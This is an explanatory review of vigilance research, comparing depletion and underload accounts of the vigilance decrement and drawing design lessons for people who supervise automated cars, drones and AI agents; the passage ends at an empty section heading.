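# Designing human supervision of automation and AI agents when theories of vigilance disagree

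## What vigilance is and how two accounts explain its decline

Supervisory monitoring means watching an automated system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Because the system nearly always works, the supervisor spends most of the time confirming that nothing needs doing. In partial driving automation, for example, the car steers and keeps its speed while the driver watches, ready to take over. Airport staff who check X-ray images of luggage do similar work, as do people who oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little instruction along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies an old "irony of automation" to overseeing AI agents: automation leaves people least prepared for rare events, which are among the cases where human oversight matters most.

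Vigilance is the ability to keep attention on a task for a long time in order to detect rare, unpredictable events. As a watch (one unbroken period of monitoring by one person) goes on, people usually detect fewer of these events or respond to them more slowly. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth began to study it in 1943, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He imitated their displays with a clock hand that occasionally jumped twice. His observers' detections fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly afterwards (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

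The decline is common but not universal. Peter Hancock argues that experimenters cause it by imposing a pointless vigil on people who did not choose it. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that detection also falls with time in realistic automated driving and in military surveillance. But they also report a study of mammogram reading in which the readers' ability to spot signs of cancer did not fall, and they note that a group's smooth average curve rarely fits any individual in the group. The decline differs from complacency, which is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants and which can be present from the first minute.

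Two families of theory explain the decline, and they imply nearly opposite designs. According to the depletion account, monitoring is hard work that uses up attention faster than it recovers, so the supervisor needs shorter watches and a lighter load. According to the underload account, monitoring is too monotonous to hold attention, so the supervisor needs more to do.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

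Suppose a supervisor inspects 1,000 items in half an hour, and 50 of them are faulty. The event rate, the number of items, normal or faulty, that the supervisor must inspect per minute, is about 33. The failure rate, which laboratory papers call signal probability, is the share of inspected items that are real failures. Here it is 5%, which is high for real work. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues put the usual laboratory rate at 2% to 5% and add that it may be lower outside the laboratory. A designer who halves the event rate without changing the failure rate also halves the number of failures the supervisor meets in an hour.

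Each inspection has four possible outcomes. If an item is faulty, the supervisor scores a hit by reporting it and a miss by letting it pass. If the item is normal, reporting it is a false alarm and letting it pass is a correct rejection. The invented counts below show two different ways a watch can go wrong.

| | Start of the watch | Later, if the supervisor has grown more cautious | Later, if the supervisor sees the difference less well |
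|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 50 faulty items) | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| Misses | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms (of 950 normal items) | 38 | 14 | 90 |
| Correct rejections | 912 | 936 | 860 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Response criterion, c | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Hits fall by the same amount in both later columns, but false alarms differ. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains signal detection theory for vigilance researchers. The theory expresses this difference using two measures, sensitivity and the response criterion. In the theory, every item gives the supervisor some amount of evidence that it is faulty. Faulty items give more evidence on average than normal ones, but the amounts overlap. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes failures from normal events, regardless of how readily they respond. It equals the distance between the two averages, in standard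 deviations. The response criterion is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a failure.

H is the share of faulty items the supervisor reports, and F is the share of normal items they report by mistake. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where a higher c means a stricter criterion. At the start of the watch, H is 0.90 and F is 0.04, so d′ is 1.28 + 1.75, or about 3.0.

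The two later supervisors need different help. The cautious one still sees faults as well as ever but has become reluctant to report them, so a reminder that missed faults do more harm than false alarms might be enough. The other has become worse at telling faults from normal items, and changing the instructions will not fix that.

In practice, a loss of sensitivity is hard to separate from a stricter criterion, because people on watch raise very few false alarms. If F is already close to zero, it can hardly fall further, so a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity when the measures are calculated. This matters to the dispute between the two accounts because most versions of the depletion account attribute the decline to a loss of sensitivity, as Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*.

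### The depletion account

Depletion theorists, whose account is also called overload or resource theory, argue that vigilance declines because active attention draws on a limited store of processing capacity. To tell a failure from a normal event, the supervisor has to attend actively to every item, including the hundreds that turn out to be fine. In their view, rest refills the store, but a continuous watch allows no rest, so the supervisor has less capacity left for each judgement and misses failures that would have been obvious at the start.

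If the chain is right, people should decline faster on harder tasks, and often they do. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman sorted the published experiments and found that sensitivity fell only where a high event rate was combined with a "successive" task, in which the observer compares each item with a standard held in memory. In a "simultaneous" task, everything needed for the comparison is on the screen. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 conditions from 42 studies, found that the loss of sensitivity was far more widespread. However, *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that in this meta-analysis a higher event rate went with a much larger loss in two of its four kinds of task and a slightly smaller loss in the other two.

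In *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance*, Helton and Warm (2008) varied difficulty by randomly assigning 176 people to signals that stood out more (high salience) or less (low salience). Salience affected both overall performance and the rate of decline. Participants' reports of thoughts unrelated to the task were related to their overall performance, but not to how fast it declined. Helton and Warm count both results as evidence against mindlessness and for depletion. How energetic participants felt afterwards was also related to the decline, but low arousal could explain that result just as easily.

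The other main support is that people find monitoring exhausting. Grier and colleagues tested this in 2003 with 64 students, who each played a quality inspector for 50 minutes, alone in a soundproof chamber. A "part" was a large green dot between two small ones, and it was faulty if one of the small dots sat 1.5 cm from the centre instead of 1 cm. Twenty parts appeared each minute, each for a fifth of a second, and one in twenty was faulty. Half the students pressed a key for faulty parts. The other half pressed it for every good part and held back for faulty ones, a design Ian Robertson and his colleagues had invented to make responding routine and therefore mindless. If mindlessness means putting less effort into the task, this second group should have found the work less demanding.

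Both groups gave their workload almost identical ratings, near the top of a standard scale, while students who sorted cards for four minutes rated theirs low. Both groups scored above the questionnaire's norms for distress, and both worried more about their performance at the end than at the beginning. Detections fell in both groups. They fell less in the group with the routine key presses, but that group also raised far more false alarms (15.8% against 3.0%).

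This is good evidence that watching feels like work, but weaker evidence that the work causes the decline. Only 16 students in each group filled in the workload scale, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. A dull task may also be tiring because it is dull, since a person has to keep bringing their attention back to it. Mindlessness theorists have replied in roughly this way. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) explains that, on their view, the effort comes from switching from a mindless to a mindful state.

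It is also unclear what resource runs out. Guidetti and colleagues favour glycogen in the cells that supply neurons with energy, and cite studies in which blood flow to the brain slowed during a watch as detections fell. Hemmerich and colleagues are more cautious, noting that many theorists leave the resource abstract, that low blood sugar had no effect on sustained attention in some studies, and that nobody has yet established a causal role for glucose or glycogen.

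### The underload account

Underload theorists start from the opposite observation, that almost nothing happens on a watch. They argue that monotony makes the observer's attention drift from the task, so the observer misses a failure when it happens. Three versions of this account differ over where attention goes.

In the low-arousal version, which is the oldest, repetition lowers the brain's general level of activation, and a drowsy observer detects less. But sleepiness alone does not easily explain the finding just described, that people find monitoring effortful and stressful.

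According to mindlessness theory, which Robertson's group proposed in 1997, the observer stays awake but starts responding automatically. After hundreds of identical normal items, the observer is no longer looking closely and gives the rare failure the same response. Robertson's group found that people with brain injuries and people who described themselves as absent-minded did worse on the group's routine key-press task, which they took as support for the theory. Grier and colleagues reply that in an older experiment, absent-minded people did as well as others on a traditional vigilance task but found it more demanding, which suggests that they were trying harder rather than that they had stopped trying.

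In the mind-wandering version, attention moves to something else, such as dinner, an argument or next week. *Reconceptualizing mind wandering from a switching perspective* lists several studies in which performance fell with time on the task while self-reported mind-wandering rose. Helton and Warm's experiment is evidence against this version, since such thoughts did not track the decline. Even when mind-wandering rises as performance falls, the correlation doesn't show which causes the other, because a mind might wander from exhaustion as well as boredom.

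The best evidence for distinguishing underload from depletion comes from making the job busier. Hemmerich and colleagues cite work in which people did worse on an undemanding monitoring task than when they had two tasks at once, and other work in which a more varied or engaging task improved performance. Extra work should not help people who are running out of capacity.

### Two positions in between

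In 2015, Thomson and colleagues proposed resource-control theory, which accepts the depletion theorists' view that mental resources are limited but holds that the total stays the same throughout a watch. People naturally tend to direct these resources to their own thoughts, and executive control, the capacity to direct attention on purpose, keeps the resources on the task. As this control weakens over time, resources shift from the task to other thoughts. The shift does no harm while the task needs only part of the total, so a supervisor with an easy display could daydream for some time before missing anything. Why control weakens is less clear. Gartenberg and colleagues write that it becomes depleted, which brings depletion back into the theory, while Hemmerich and colleagues say that people adopt less effortful strategies once they learn how rarely failures occur. *A vigilance decrement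 comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that vigilance and executive control decline together, but Hemmerich and colleagues describe a correlation between the two declines as relatively small and cite another study in which control did not decline.

Opportunity-cost theory, proposed by Kurzban and colleagues in 2013, explains the decline as an unconscious decision to reduce effort. People cannot use the attention they give to monitoring for anything else, so they continually weigh the benefit of carrying on against the value of what they are passing up. After a long stretch in which nothing has happened, the alternatives look better, and people withdraw effort they could still have made. On this view, pay, interest or a sense that the job matters should keep performance up without any rest. Rewards do help, although Hemmerich and colleagues note that the improvement may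 be brief.

### Where the dispute stands

Depletion was long the majority view, and as late as 2023 Guidetti and colleagues wrote that it had far more support than its rival. Recent results have made that claim harder to defend.

Researchers have long used memory load to show that harder tasks wear people out sooner. Gartenberg and colleagues gave 57 students a 40-minute vigilance task, with or without a memory requirement, and adjusted how long items stayed on screen to each person's ability. The memory task produced a steeper decline only when the analysis imposed a deadline and counted slow answers as misses. Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, expected memory load to cause larger losses in 30 adults but found no steeper fall in accuracy. Participants made more false alarms in the task without the load.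 Designers still should not assume that memory load is harmless, because in many real tasks a late response is a failure, as when a driver notices a stopped lorry a second too late.

Feedback provides a sharper test. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, argue that if vigilance declines because capacity is depleted, showing people their scores may motivate them to try harder and improve their overall performance, but it cannot stop the decline because it gives them no rest. They had 595 students search for a target character for nine minutes. All the students had a ten-second pause after each block, and half also saw their accuracy. Sensitivity fell by a standardized 0.60 from the first block to the last without feedback but hardly changed with it, partly because the students who received feedback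 improved after the first block. In a second experiment, with 99 students over 18 minutes, the drops were 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it. A third experiment, with 281 students at another university, found no effect of feedback. These students performed better overall, and Robison and colleagues suggested that differences in cognitive ability might explain the result. A defender of depletion could say that feedback teaches people to use their capacity more efficiently. But then the decline would depend on how people manage their capacity, which is close to what resource-control theorists already believe.

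Researchers also disagree about how to measure the decline. In another paper, Thomson and colleagues asked people to spot the names of four-legged animals and included the names of other creatures as near misses, so that there would be false alarms to count. When they compared the targets with these near misses alone, the criterion still grew stricter over time, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Fraulini and colleagues have disputed these methods. Other researchers have since separated out a third component, the lapse, in which the observer fails to respond however obvious the signal is. Klein and Feltmate report that, in one large dataset, this analysis replaced evidence for a loss of sensitivity with evidence for lapses. Lapses could come from mind-wandering, but depletion theorists also expect them from exhaustion. Klein and Feltmate still think it unwarranted to dismiss sensitivity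 loss in all vigilance tasks.

Reviewers have not settled on one explanation. Klein and Feltmate find some truth in each and expect several to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the situation. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, also hold that no single framework accounts for the decrement, although the new studies they introduce give more support to motivation. In two of these studies, when motivation and interest were greater, mind-wandering or media multitasking increased less and performance fell less. The accounts could also be reconciled if too little load and too much load both worsen the decline. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one experiment in which only an intermediate load prevented the decline, but add that the effect does not always replicate.

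### What each account predicts for a designer

A change to the job can raise the number of failures the supervisor catches over the whole watch, or it can reduce the decline in detection from start to finish. The two accounts often agree about the first effect and disagree mostly about the second. An employer may reasonably care more about the first, unless watches are so long that performance in the last hours matters most.

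Underload theories also differ on the effect of lowering the event rate. Fewer items make the watch duller, which should worsen the decline if low arousal or mind-wandering is the cause. The effect is less clear under mindlessness theory, because fewer repetitions also make a routine less likely to form. According to Guidetti and colleagues, mindlessness theory firmly predicts that engagement will reduce the decline, but does not predict that higher demand alone will. So any activity a designer adds has to occupy the mind, which a faster stream of identical items may not do.

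Under most of the intermediate positions, the effect of a second task depends on the circumstances. In resource-control theory, the task helps if it displaces daydreaming and does harm if it takes resources the watch needs. In opportunity-cost theory, it may be worse than daydreaming if it is the more attractive use of the supervisor's time. The predictions in the table follow from the causal chains above and apply to a watch that is otherwise unchanged.

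| Change to the job | Depletion account | Underload account | Agree or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the watch | Fewer misses: the watch ends before capacity runs low, and rest restores it | Fewer misses: monotony has less time to act, and a change of activity restores attention | **Agree** on shorter watches; **conflict** on whether the break should be restful or stimulating |
| Lower the event rate | Smaller decline: fewer judgements per minute use less capacity | Larger decline from low arousal or mind-wandering; unclear for mindlessness | **Conflict**, except perhaps for mindlessness |
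| Add a second task | Larger decline: both tasks draw on limited capacity | Smaller decline, if the task occupies the mind and leaves the supervisor able to watch | **Conflict** |
| Make failures easier to see | More failures caught and a smaller decline: each judgement costs less | More failures caught, but little change in the decline, because the watch is as dull as before | **Agree** on more detections overall; **conflict** on whether the decline flattens |

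## Setting how much the supervisor has to watch

The load on a supervisor depends mainly on five things. It rises with the event rate and with the number of systems, since each additional aircraft, car or AI agent brings its own events and another place to look. It also rises when the supervisor cannot predict where a failure will appear, when failures look much like normal behaviour, and when the supervisor has to remember things such as what each system was doing a minute ago.

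Part of this load is easy to calculate. If each of N systems produces λ events a minute and each event takes t seconds to inspect, inspection takes Nλt seconds of every minute. Ten systems that each produce one event every two minutes, at six seconds an event, keep the supervisor busy for 30 seconds of every minute. This calculation works only if events wait in a queue. If events disappear unless the supervisor is looking, the supervisor also has to watch between events and gets no rest.

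Depletion theorists would reduce all five, while underload theorists warn against reducing them too far. They disagree mostly about lowering the event rate or taking systems away, because those changes leave the supervisor with less to do. A clearer display, or a written record of what each system last did, makes each judgement easier without reducing the number of judgements.

### Busier and quieter drives

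Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton studied people supervising a simulated car with partial automation. In their first experiment (2018), drivers detected fewer hazards as the drive went on and responded more slowly to those they detected. They also reported high workload and stress. Either account can explain this decline, so in a second experiment (2019) the researchers varied how much the drivers had to watch.

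Sixty students with driving licences each supervised the car for 40 minutes as it travelled through fog at 60 mph. At each junction another car waited, visible for only a third of a second. About one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one. Half the drivers passed 15 waiting cars a minute and half passed 30. In each half, the cars alternated predictably between left and right for some drivers and appeared on a random side for the others.

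Drivers detected more of the dangerous cars at the slower rate, and more when they knew which side to watch. Detection fell over the drive, with no reliable change after the second ten minutes. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton concluded that overload probably caused the decline.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. If the depletion account is right, detection should fall faster among drivers with more to watch. On average it did, falling by 20 percentage points with the fast rate and random sides and by 6 points with the slow rate and alternating sides. But the difference was not statistically reliable, possibly because each group had only 15 drivers. The scores were also coarse. At the slow rate a driver met eight dangerous cars in each ten minutes, so one extra miss lowered that driver's score by 12.5 points, and a fall of 6 points amounts to about half a car per driver.

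Without that difference, the main finding is that busier drivers detected less overall. Almost any theory allows for this, because someone who judges twice as many cars, or searches two places at once, will make more mistakes even when fresh. The finding counts against the simple underload prediction that busier drivers detect more, but only over the range tested, where even the less busy drivers had a car to judge every four seconds. By contrast, McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, cite an analysis in which a partially automated car needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph.

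The researchers also relied on a loss of sensitivity during the drive, but the loss was small, and drivers became more cautious at the same time. One car in ten had been dangerous during practice, so drivers may have started the main drive too ready to press the button. About 14% of the detection scores were perfect and 11% of the false-alarm scores were zero, and sensitivity is hard to estimate from scores at those extremes.

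Drivers watching 30 cars a minute missed more than drivers watching 15, but rated their workload no higher. Each driver had experienced only one rate and so had nothing to compare it with. Most supervisors are in the same position, so a designer who asks them whether they have too much to watch may get no warning.

### Two hours with four aircraft

Ryan Wohleber, Gerald Matthews and colleagues (2019) studied a much quieter job. They had 131 students each supervise four simulated unmanned aircraft for two hours, with about two tasks a minute. In one task, the students counted green diamonds among other symbols on an aerial image. In a harder one, they checked whether the automation had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked almost the same as friendly ones. The automation recommended an answer in both tasks, and was right 87% of the time for some students and 60% for the rest.

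When the automation was unreliable, accuracy on the tanks held up for the first 45 minutes, fell over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. With reliable automation, accuracy followed the same pattern but changed less. Accuracy at counting diamonds wavered in the first hour but mostly stayed close to its starting level in the second hour.

Depletion explains part of this. The decline was clearest in the harder task, and it was larger when poor automation left the students more to check. But the students rated their workload at only 36 out of 100 on average, and they recovered without a rest. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that even light work can drain capacity slowly, and that the students made a final effort because they could see the aircraft nearing the end of their routes. But if a final effort restored accuracy, some of the earlier decline probably came from the students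 trying less hard. They also reported a large drop in engagement with no rise in distress, and after 45 minutes they let more images expire unopened.

The experiment varied the automation's reliability but kept the number of aircraft at four, so it cannot show how many aircraft one person can supervise. It is still relevant to recognising when someone has too many or too few. In an earlier experiment, Jinchao Lin and colleagues made the same simulator very demanding, and overloaded operators tended to be less accurate, leave more images unopened and use the automation less. In the quiet version, as time passed, students also left more images unopened and agreed less often with the automation about the tanks. A supervisor who ignores items and recommendations could therefore have too much to do or too little.

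### Changing the load within one task

The driving and aircraft experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show where a moderate load lies. In *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024) showed everyone the same displays and changed only the instructions. Most displays showed a row of arrows. People with one task responded only when the central arrow was out of line. People with two tasks also had to stop a countdown that sometimes appeared, and people with three also had to report which way the arrow pointed.

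In an earlier experiment with this task, Luna and colleagues found that only the intermediate load, two tasks, prevented the decline. In the 2024 experiment, detection fell about equally with one task and with two, and more steeply with three.

This is better evidence for depletion than the driving results, because here the decline itself grew with the load. But the three-task results came from earlier studies, so the researchers had not assigned people to the three loads at random. People with three tasks were also struggling from the start, detecting only 82% of the misplaced arrows in the first block, against 94% to 96% for the others. And misplaced arrows appeared in a fifth of trials, far more often than the rare failures a supervisor watches for. The similar declines with one and two tasks fit resource-control theory, if both loads left people with capacity to spare.

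Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, varied the pace of a task within each session. Participants pressed a pedal for every letter except X, with gaps of one, two or four seconds between letters. When this was the only task, responses slowed most over the session at the longest gaps, as underload theorists would expect. Participants then repeated it while tracking a moving target with a cursor. This time responses slowed at much the same rate at every pace, and participants detected about one percentage point fewer letters at the fastest pace than at the slowest. Rann and Almor conclude that several mechanisms operate together. But each session lasted only 12 minutes, the two sessions always ran in the same order, and four letters in five required a response, so the experiment is a poor guide to long watches for rare failures.

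Results on memory load are just as mixed. Gartenberg and colleagues describe their memory task as producing a steeper decline under a response deadline, but in their analysis, people doing the memory task with the deadline were less accurate overall and declined no faster. Guidetti and colleagues report an experiment by Desmond and colleagues in which performance fell more steeply in the version without a memory requirement.

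Gartenberg's group also tracked eye movements during a task in which participants had to look at two letters on each trial. As the watch went on, participants took longer to look at each letter and longer to respond, and they looked at both letters less often. This happened with and without the memory requirement. If supervisors miss failures because they have slowed down, giving them more time for each item may help as much as giving them fewer items.

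A job can also tire people in ways that show only afterward. *Fatigue and Human Performance* describes a comparison by Smith and colleagues of three 45-minute tasks. Performance fell during the simplest task, which required only vigilance, but not during the two that also required people to suppress responses. However, on a three-minute reaction test given before and after each task, people slowed only after the two more complex tasks. The tasks differed in more than load, so the comparison cannot settle the dispute. Still, a designer who measures performance only during the watch could miss a decline in how well the supervisor does the next task.

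### When there is too little to watch

Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit the demand when a task requires little attention. They call this malleable attentional resources theory. Applied researchers usually treat capacity as fixed during a task. To illustrate the theory with invented numbers, suppose that dealing with a failure takes 60 units of attention, and that a supervisor has 80 available after being moderately busy but only 40 after being idle. The idle supervisor could then fail at something well within their normal ability.

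On this theory, the danger is a sudden rise in demand, as when automation fails and hands control back. People should cope better if demand rises gradually. A designer who can foresee a difficult stretch, such as roadworks ahead of an automated car, could involve the driver more before the car reaches it.

The direct evidence for the theory is thin. In its first test, Young and Stanton gave people a secondary task and divided their correct responses by the time they spent looking at it. People with a lighter main workload gave fewer correct responses per second of looking, which Young and Stanton took as a sign of reduced capacity. But people with little else to do may look at the secondary task for longer than they need to, which would lower the ratio without any change in capacity. Young and Stanton also cite studies in which people actively controlling a system detected failures better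 than people monitoring it. But earlier researchers had attributed this to the physical feedback that active controllers get, which may help them understand the system better.

McWilliams and Ward also think underload is the main danger in partial driving automation. Motorway driving is already monotonous, and automation removes most of the driver's remaining tasks. In the studies they review, drivers often rated their workload lower after automated driving than after manual driving, and they reported feeling less engaged and letting their minds wander more. Greenlee's drivers, however, rated their workload as high, most likely because they had to judge a car every few seconds.

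Researchers who take both sets of findings seriously often distinguish active fatigue, which comes from a sustained high load, from passive fatigue, which comes from having too little to do. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, match active fatigue to the depletion account and passive fatigue to the underload account. They trace passive fatigue to a brainstem system that regulates arousal. As a task becomes less worthwhile, activity in this system changes and attention spreads to other things. They doubt that active fatigue comes from a fuel running out, since the brain uses almost as much energy at rest as during a task. They suggest that it comes instead from connections between brain cells strengthening during waking activity until sleep restores the balance. But a process that builds up over a waking day seems unlikely to explain a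 fall in detection within 20 minutes.

The distinction between active and passive fatigue fits the two simulator studies. Greenlee's drivers reported high workload and rising distress, as expected with active fatigue. Wohleber's students lost engagement without becoming distressed, which looks like passive fatigue. But researchers do not always separate the two. McWilliams and Ward define passive fatigue as the depletion of attentional resources by a low-demand task, so under their definition depletion also explains the effects of underload.

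McWilliams and Ward draw the relation between load and performance as an upside-down U, with underload on the left and overload on the right. This is plausible, but a researcher can explain any experimental result afterward by placing the task on whichever side of the curve fits. The curve can guide designers only if they can locate the peak beforehand, and the two attempts to find one with the arrow task gave conflicting results.

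### Telling the supervisor when to look

Cueing means alerting the supervisor when a failure is likely, so that they can watch less closely the rest of the time. In *Diagnostic Monitoring Of Vigilance Decrement Using EEG Workload Indices*, Kamzanova, Kustubayeva and Matthews (2012) tested cueing with 92 students, who watched for 40 minutes for pairs of aircraft on a collision course. Every ten minutes, the students saw 380 harmless displays, ten collision courses and ten appearances of the word "LOOK". Half the students were told to ignore the word, which for them was unrelated to the collisions. The other half knew that a collision course would probably follow within five displays of the word, as it did nine times in ten.

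Cued students detected more signals than uncued students, raised fewer false alarms (3.7% against 8.5%) and rated their workload lower. Their response times stayed steady, while uncued students slowed down. But cueing did not reliably reduce the decline in detections over the watch, although an earlier experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues with much the same task had found that it did. Cued students also reported losing more energy, which may mean that cueing made the job duller as well as easier.

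One in ten collision courses came without a cue. Kamzanova and colleagues do not report how many of these the students caught, and it may be hard to tell from the overall score, because a student who paid attention only after a cue could still have caught 90% of all collision courses.

The trade-off is simple to write down. If the cue announces a share c of all failures, the supervisor catches

c × (share of announced failures caught) + (1 − c) × (share of unannounced failures caught).

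Suppose a supervisor catches 80% of failures without cues. With cues, the same supervisor catches 95% of the failures they signal but, having come to rely on them, only 20% of the rest. If the cues signal 90% of failures, the supervisor catches 87.5% overall. If they signal 70%, the supervisor catches only 72.5%. With these invented figures, the cues help only if they signal more than 80% of failures. Research on automated aids in general points to a similar limit. Wickens and Dixon compared 20 studies in 2007 and found that automation less than about 70% reliable was worse than none.

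Cues can help a supervisor catch more failures overall while making them miss more of the failures that no cue flags. In the example with the 90% cue, the supervisor goes from missing one uncued failure in five to missing four in five. Uncued failures may be the most serious, since a designer can build a cue only for a failure they have foreseen. A supervisor with cues should therefore also inspect some items that no cue has flagged, and the designer should score uncued failures separately.

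### Choosing how many systems one person watches

None of these experiments shows how many systems one person should supervise. The upper and lower limits depend on the job, so a designer has to find them by trial. The following procedure works whichever theory of vigilance is right.

1. Estimate the upper limit from the busiest period. Calculate Nλt for that period, then allow for the time it takes to deal with a failure. Suppose each system fails once in ten hours on average and each failure occupies the supervisor for five minutes. With 20 systems, there is about a 15% chance that another one fails during those five minutes. With ten, the chance is about 7%. These figures assume that failures are independent. If the systems share software, one fault could stop them all at once, and no calculation of this kind will cover that.

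2. Make each judgement easier before reducing the number of judgements. Show failures in a predictable place, make them look different from normal behaviour, display the history the supervisor would otherwise have to remember, and relax any deadline that is not necessary.

3. Try at least three numbers of systems, all below the upper limit, in watches of the full length. With only two, the designer could not detect a best number in the middle. Plant the same number of artificial failures in each condition, enough that a single miss barely changes the score, and leave some of them uncued. With more systems, the planted failures will then be a smaller share of all events, which the designer should remember when comparing the results.

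4. Judge each number by the worst part of the watch. An average over two hours could hide an hour like the one in which Wohleber's students did badly. If detection improves as systems are added, the smaller number was too few. If two numbers do equally well, choose the smaller, because it leaves more slack when two systems fail together. If even the largest safe number leaves the supervisor idle, other work may have to fill the gap.

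5. Repeat the trial when the automation changes. More reliable systems produce fewer events that need attention, so a number that once kept the supervisor occupied may later leave them with almost nothing to do.

Between trials, the designer can look for signs that the number of systems is wrong. The signs in the table are inferred from the experiments and theories above, and most are ambiguous by themselves. For example, unopened items appeared in both the demanding and the quiet aircraft simulations, so their timing is more informative than their count. The clearest test is to change the number of systems for a few watches.

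| What to check | Too many systems | Too few systems |
|---|---|---|
| When the supervisor misses failures | In busy spells, or when two events coincide | In quiet spells, or at the first event after one |
| Items left unopened | Common whenever events come quickly, even early in the watch | More common as the watch goes on, even when the queue is short |
| How the supervisor feels | Strained and distressed | Disengaged, without much distress |
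| What happens with fewer systems | Detection improves | Detection stays the same or gets worse |

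## Giving the supervisor something to do

Underload theorists advise keeping the supervisor busier. A designer can add an unrelated task, such as a quiz question every few minutes, to break up the monotony. The designer can also make the watching more active, for example by requiring an air traffic controller to click on each aircraft that enters the display. Or the designer can periodically hand the automation's job back to the supervisor for a while. Engineers call systems that shift work back and forth this way adaptive automation, and *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping people occupied without overloading them.

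Depletion theorists expect unrelated tasks and added duties to make the decline steeper. They should also expect detection to drop as soon as a quiz question arrives, because under their theory, according to Wohleber and colleagues, performance on a demanding watch depends on how much capacity a person can supply. The theory is less clear about manual control, which replaces monitoring for a while. If controlling a system uses different capacities from watching it, a period of manual work might even let the supervisor recover.

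### Eight questions in 45 minutes

Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, tested the effect of asking people unrelated questions during a task much like the one Greenlee and her colleagues had used. They showed 117 students with driving licences a 45-minute video of the road from a partially automated car. Of the 1,350 oncoming vehicles, one every two seconds, 68 crossed the centre line, and the students had five seconds to press the space bar each time.

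Mishler and Chen randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group only watched. The other two also heard eight recorded questions at unpredictable times and answered yes or no aloud. One of these groups heard simple general knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The other heard questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles per hour, and had to look to the right-hand side of the road for the answer.

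Mishler and Chen reasoned that the road questions should have the larger effect under either account. If underload causes the decline, the questions should help more because they engage the driver with the scene, and if depletion causes it, they should do more harm because they use the driver's eyes.

Students asked general-knowledge questions detected 98.0% of the hazards, while those asked road questions and those asked no questions both detected 94.5%. A simple underload account cannot explain why the road questions did not improve detection, and a simple depletion account cannot explain why any extra task helped or why the more demanding one did no harm.

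Students in the general-knowledge group missed about 1.4 hazardous cars each, and those in the other groups about 3.7. The difference grew during the drive. Detection in the other two groups fell until the third quarter, while in the general-knowledge group it fell only between the first quarter and the second. The general-knowledge group also became less reluctant to report hazards than the others did. But responses slowed in all three groups, by a little under a tenth of a second on average, and the questions did not reliably affect this slowing, how engaged the students felt or how hard they found the work. The students' self-reports fit poorly with the idea that the questions helped by engaging people, although Mishler and Chen suggest that the students may not have been able to report such changes accurately.

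The scores were also close to the maximum. In the first quarter the average was 98.7%, or about one missed hazard for every four or five drivers, so no intervention could have shown a benefit. Later the average was around 94%, but scores were widely spread, which means most drivers missed one hazard or none and a few missed several. A few inattentive drivers could noticeably change their group's average. The statistical tests make chance alone an unlikely explanation, but the result needs repeating with hazards that are harder to see.

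### Where the added task sends the eyes

Mishler and Chen explain their results by combining the two accounts. They suggest that both sets of questions made the drivers more engaged, but that the road questions also competed with the monitoring task for the drivers' vision, which cancelled out the benefit.

One difficulty with this explanation is that none of the questions coincided with a hazard, so no driver missed a hazardous car while looking at a road sign to answer one. The harm must have come at other times, and eight glances at the roadside are probably too few, compared with 1,350 cars, to exhaust anything. The explanation is more convincing if the road questions changed what drivers did between questions. A driver who expects to be asked about signs may keep checking the right-hand side of the road, while the hazards come from the opposite lane. Eye tracking could show whether this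 happened.

The two sets of questions differed in subject as well as in the sense people had to use. An experimenter could separate the two differences by showing general-knowledge questions on a screen and asking questions about the drive that people can answer by ear, such as whether they have just heard a siren.

A 2012 study by Pop and colleagues, cited by Mishler and Chen, suggests that an added visual task does not always harm monitoring. The researchers trained 16 students for six weeks on an air traffic control simulator, then had them watch for failures in the technology that keeps aircraft apart. In the more engaging version, the students clicked on each aircraft as it entered the airspace. Their detection stopped declining over the watch, but only after extended practice. Clicking on an aircraft requires vision, as reading a speed limit does, but it directs the controller's eyes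 to something they should already be watching. So where the supervisor looks may matter more than whether the added task is visual.

Moving the added task to another sense does not make it safe either. In *Is Semantic Vigilance Impaired by Narrative Memory Demands?* (Epling, Edgar and colleagues, 2019), 35 students watched words flash on a screen and pressed a key for the names of living things. In one condition they also listened to a story about a building fire, knowing that a memory test would follow. In the other they heard scrambled pieces of such stories, which they could ignore. They detected 61.6% of the living things with the story and 65.9% with the scrambled sound. Detection did not decline over the five minutes in either condition, so the experiment shows that the story lowered detection from the start, but not whether such a task makes detection decline faster. Although the students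 heard the story and saw the words on the screen, both tasks involved understanding words, and the story had no point at which they could stop attending.

### What the supervisor has to remember

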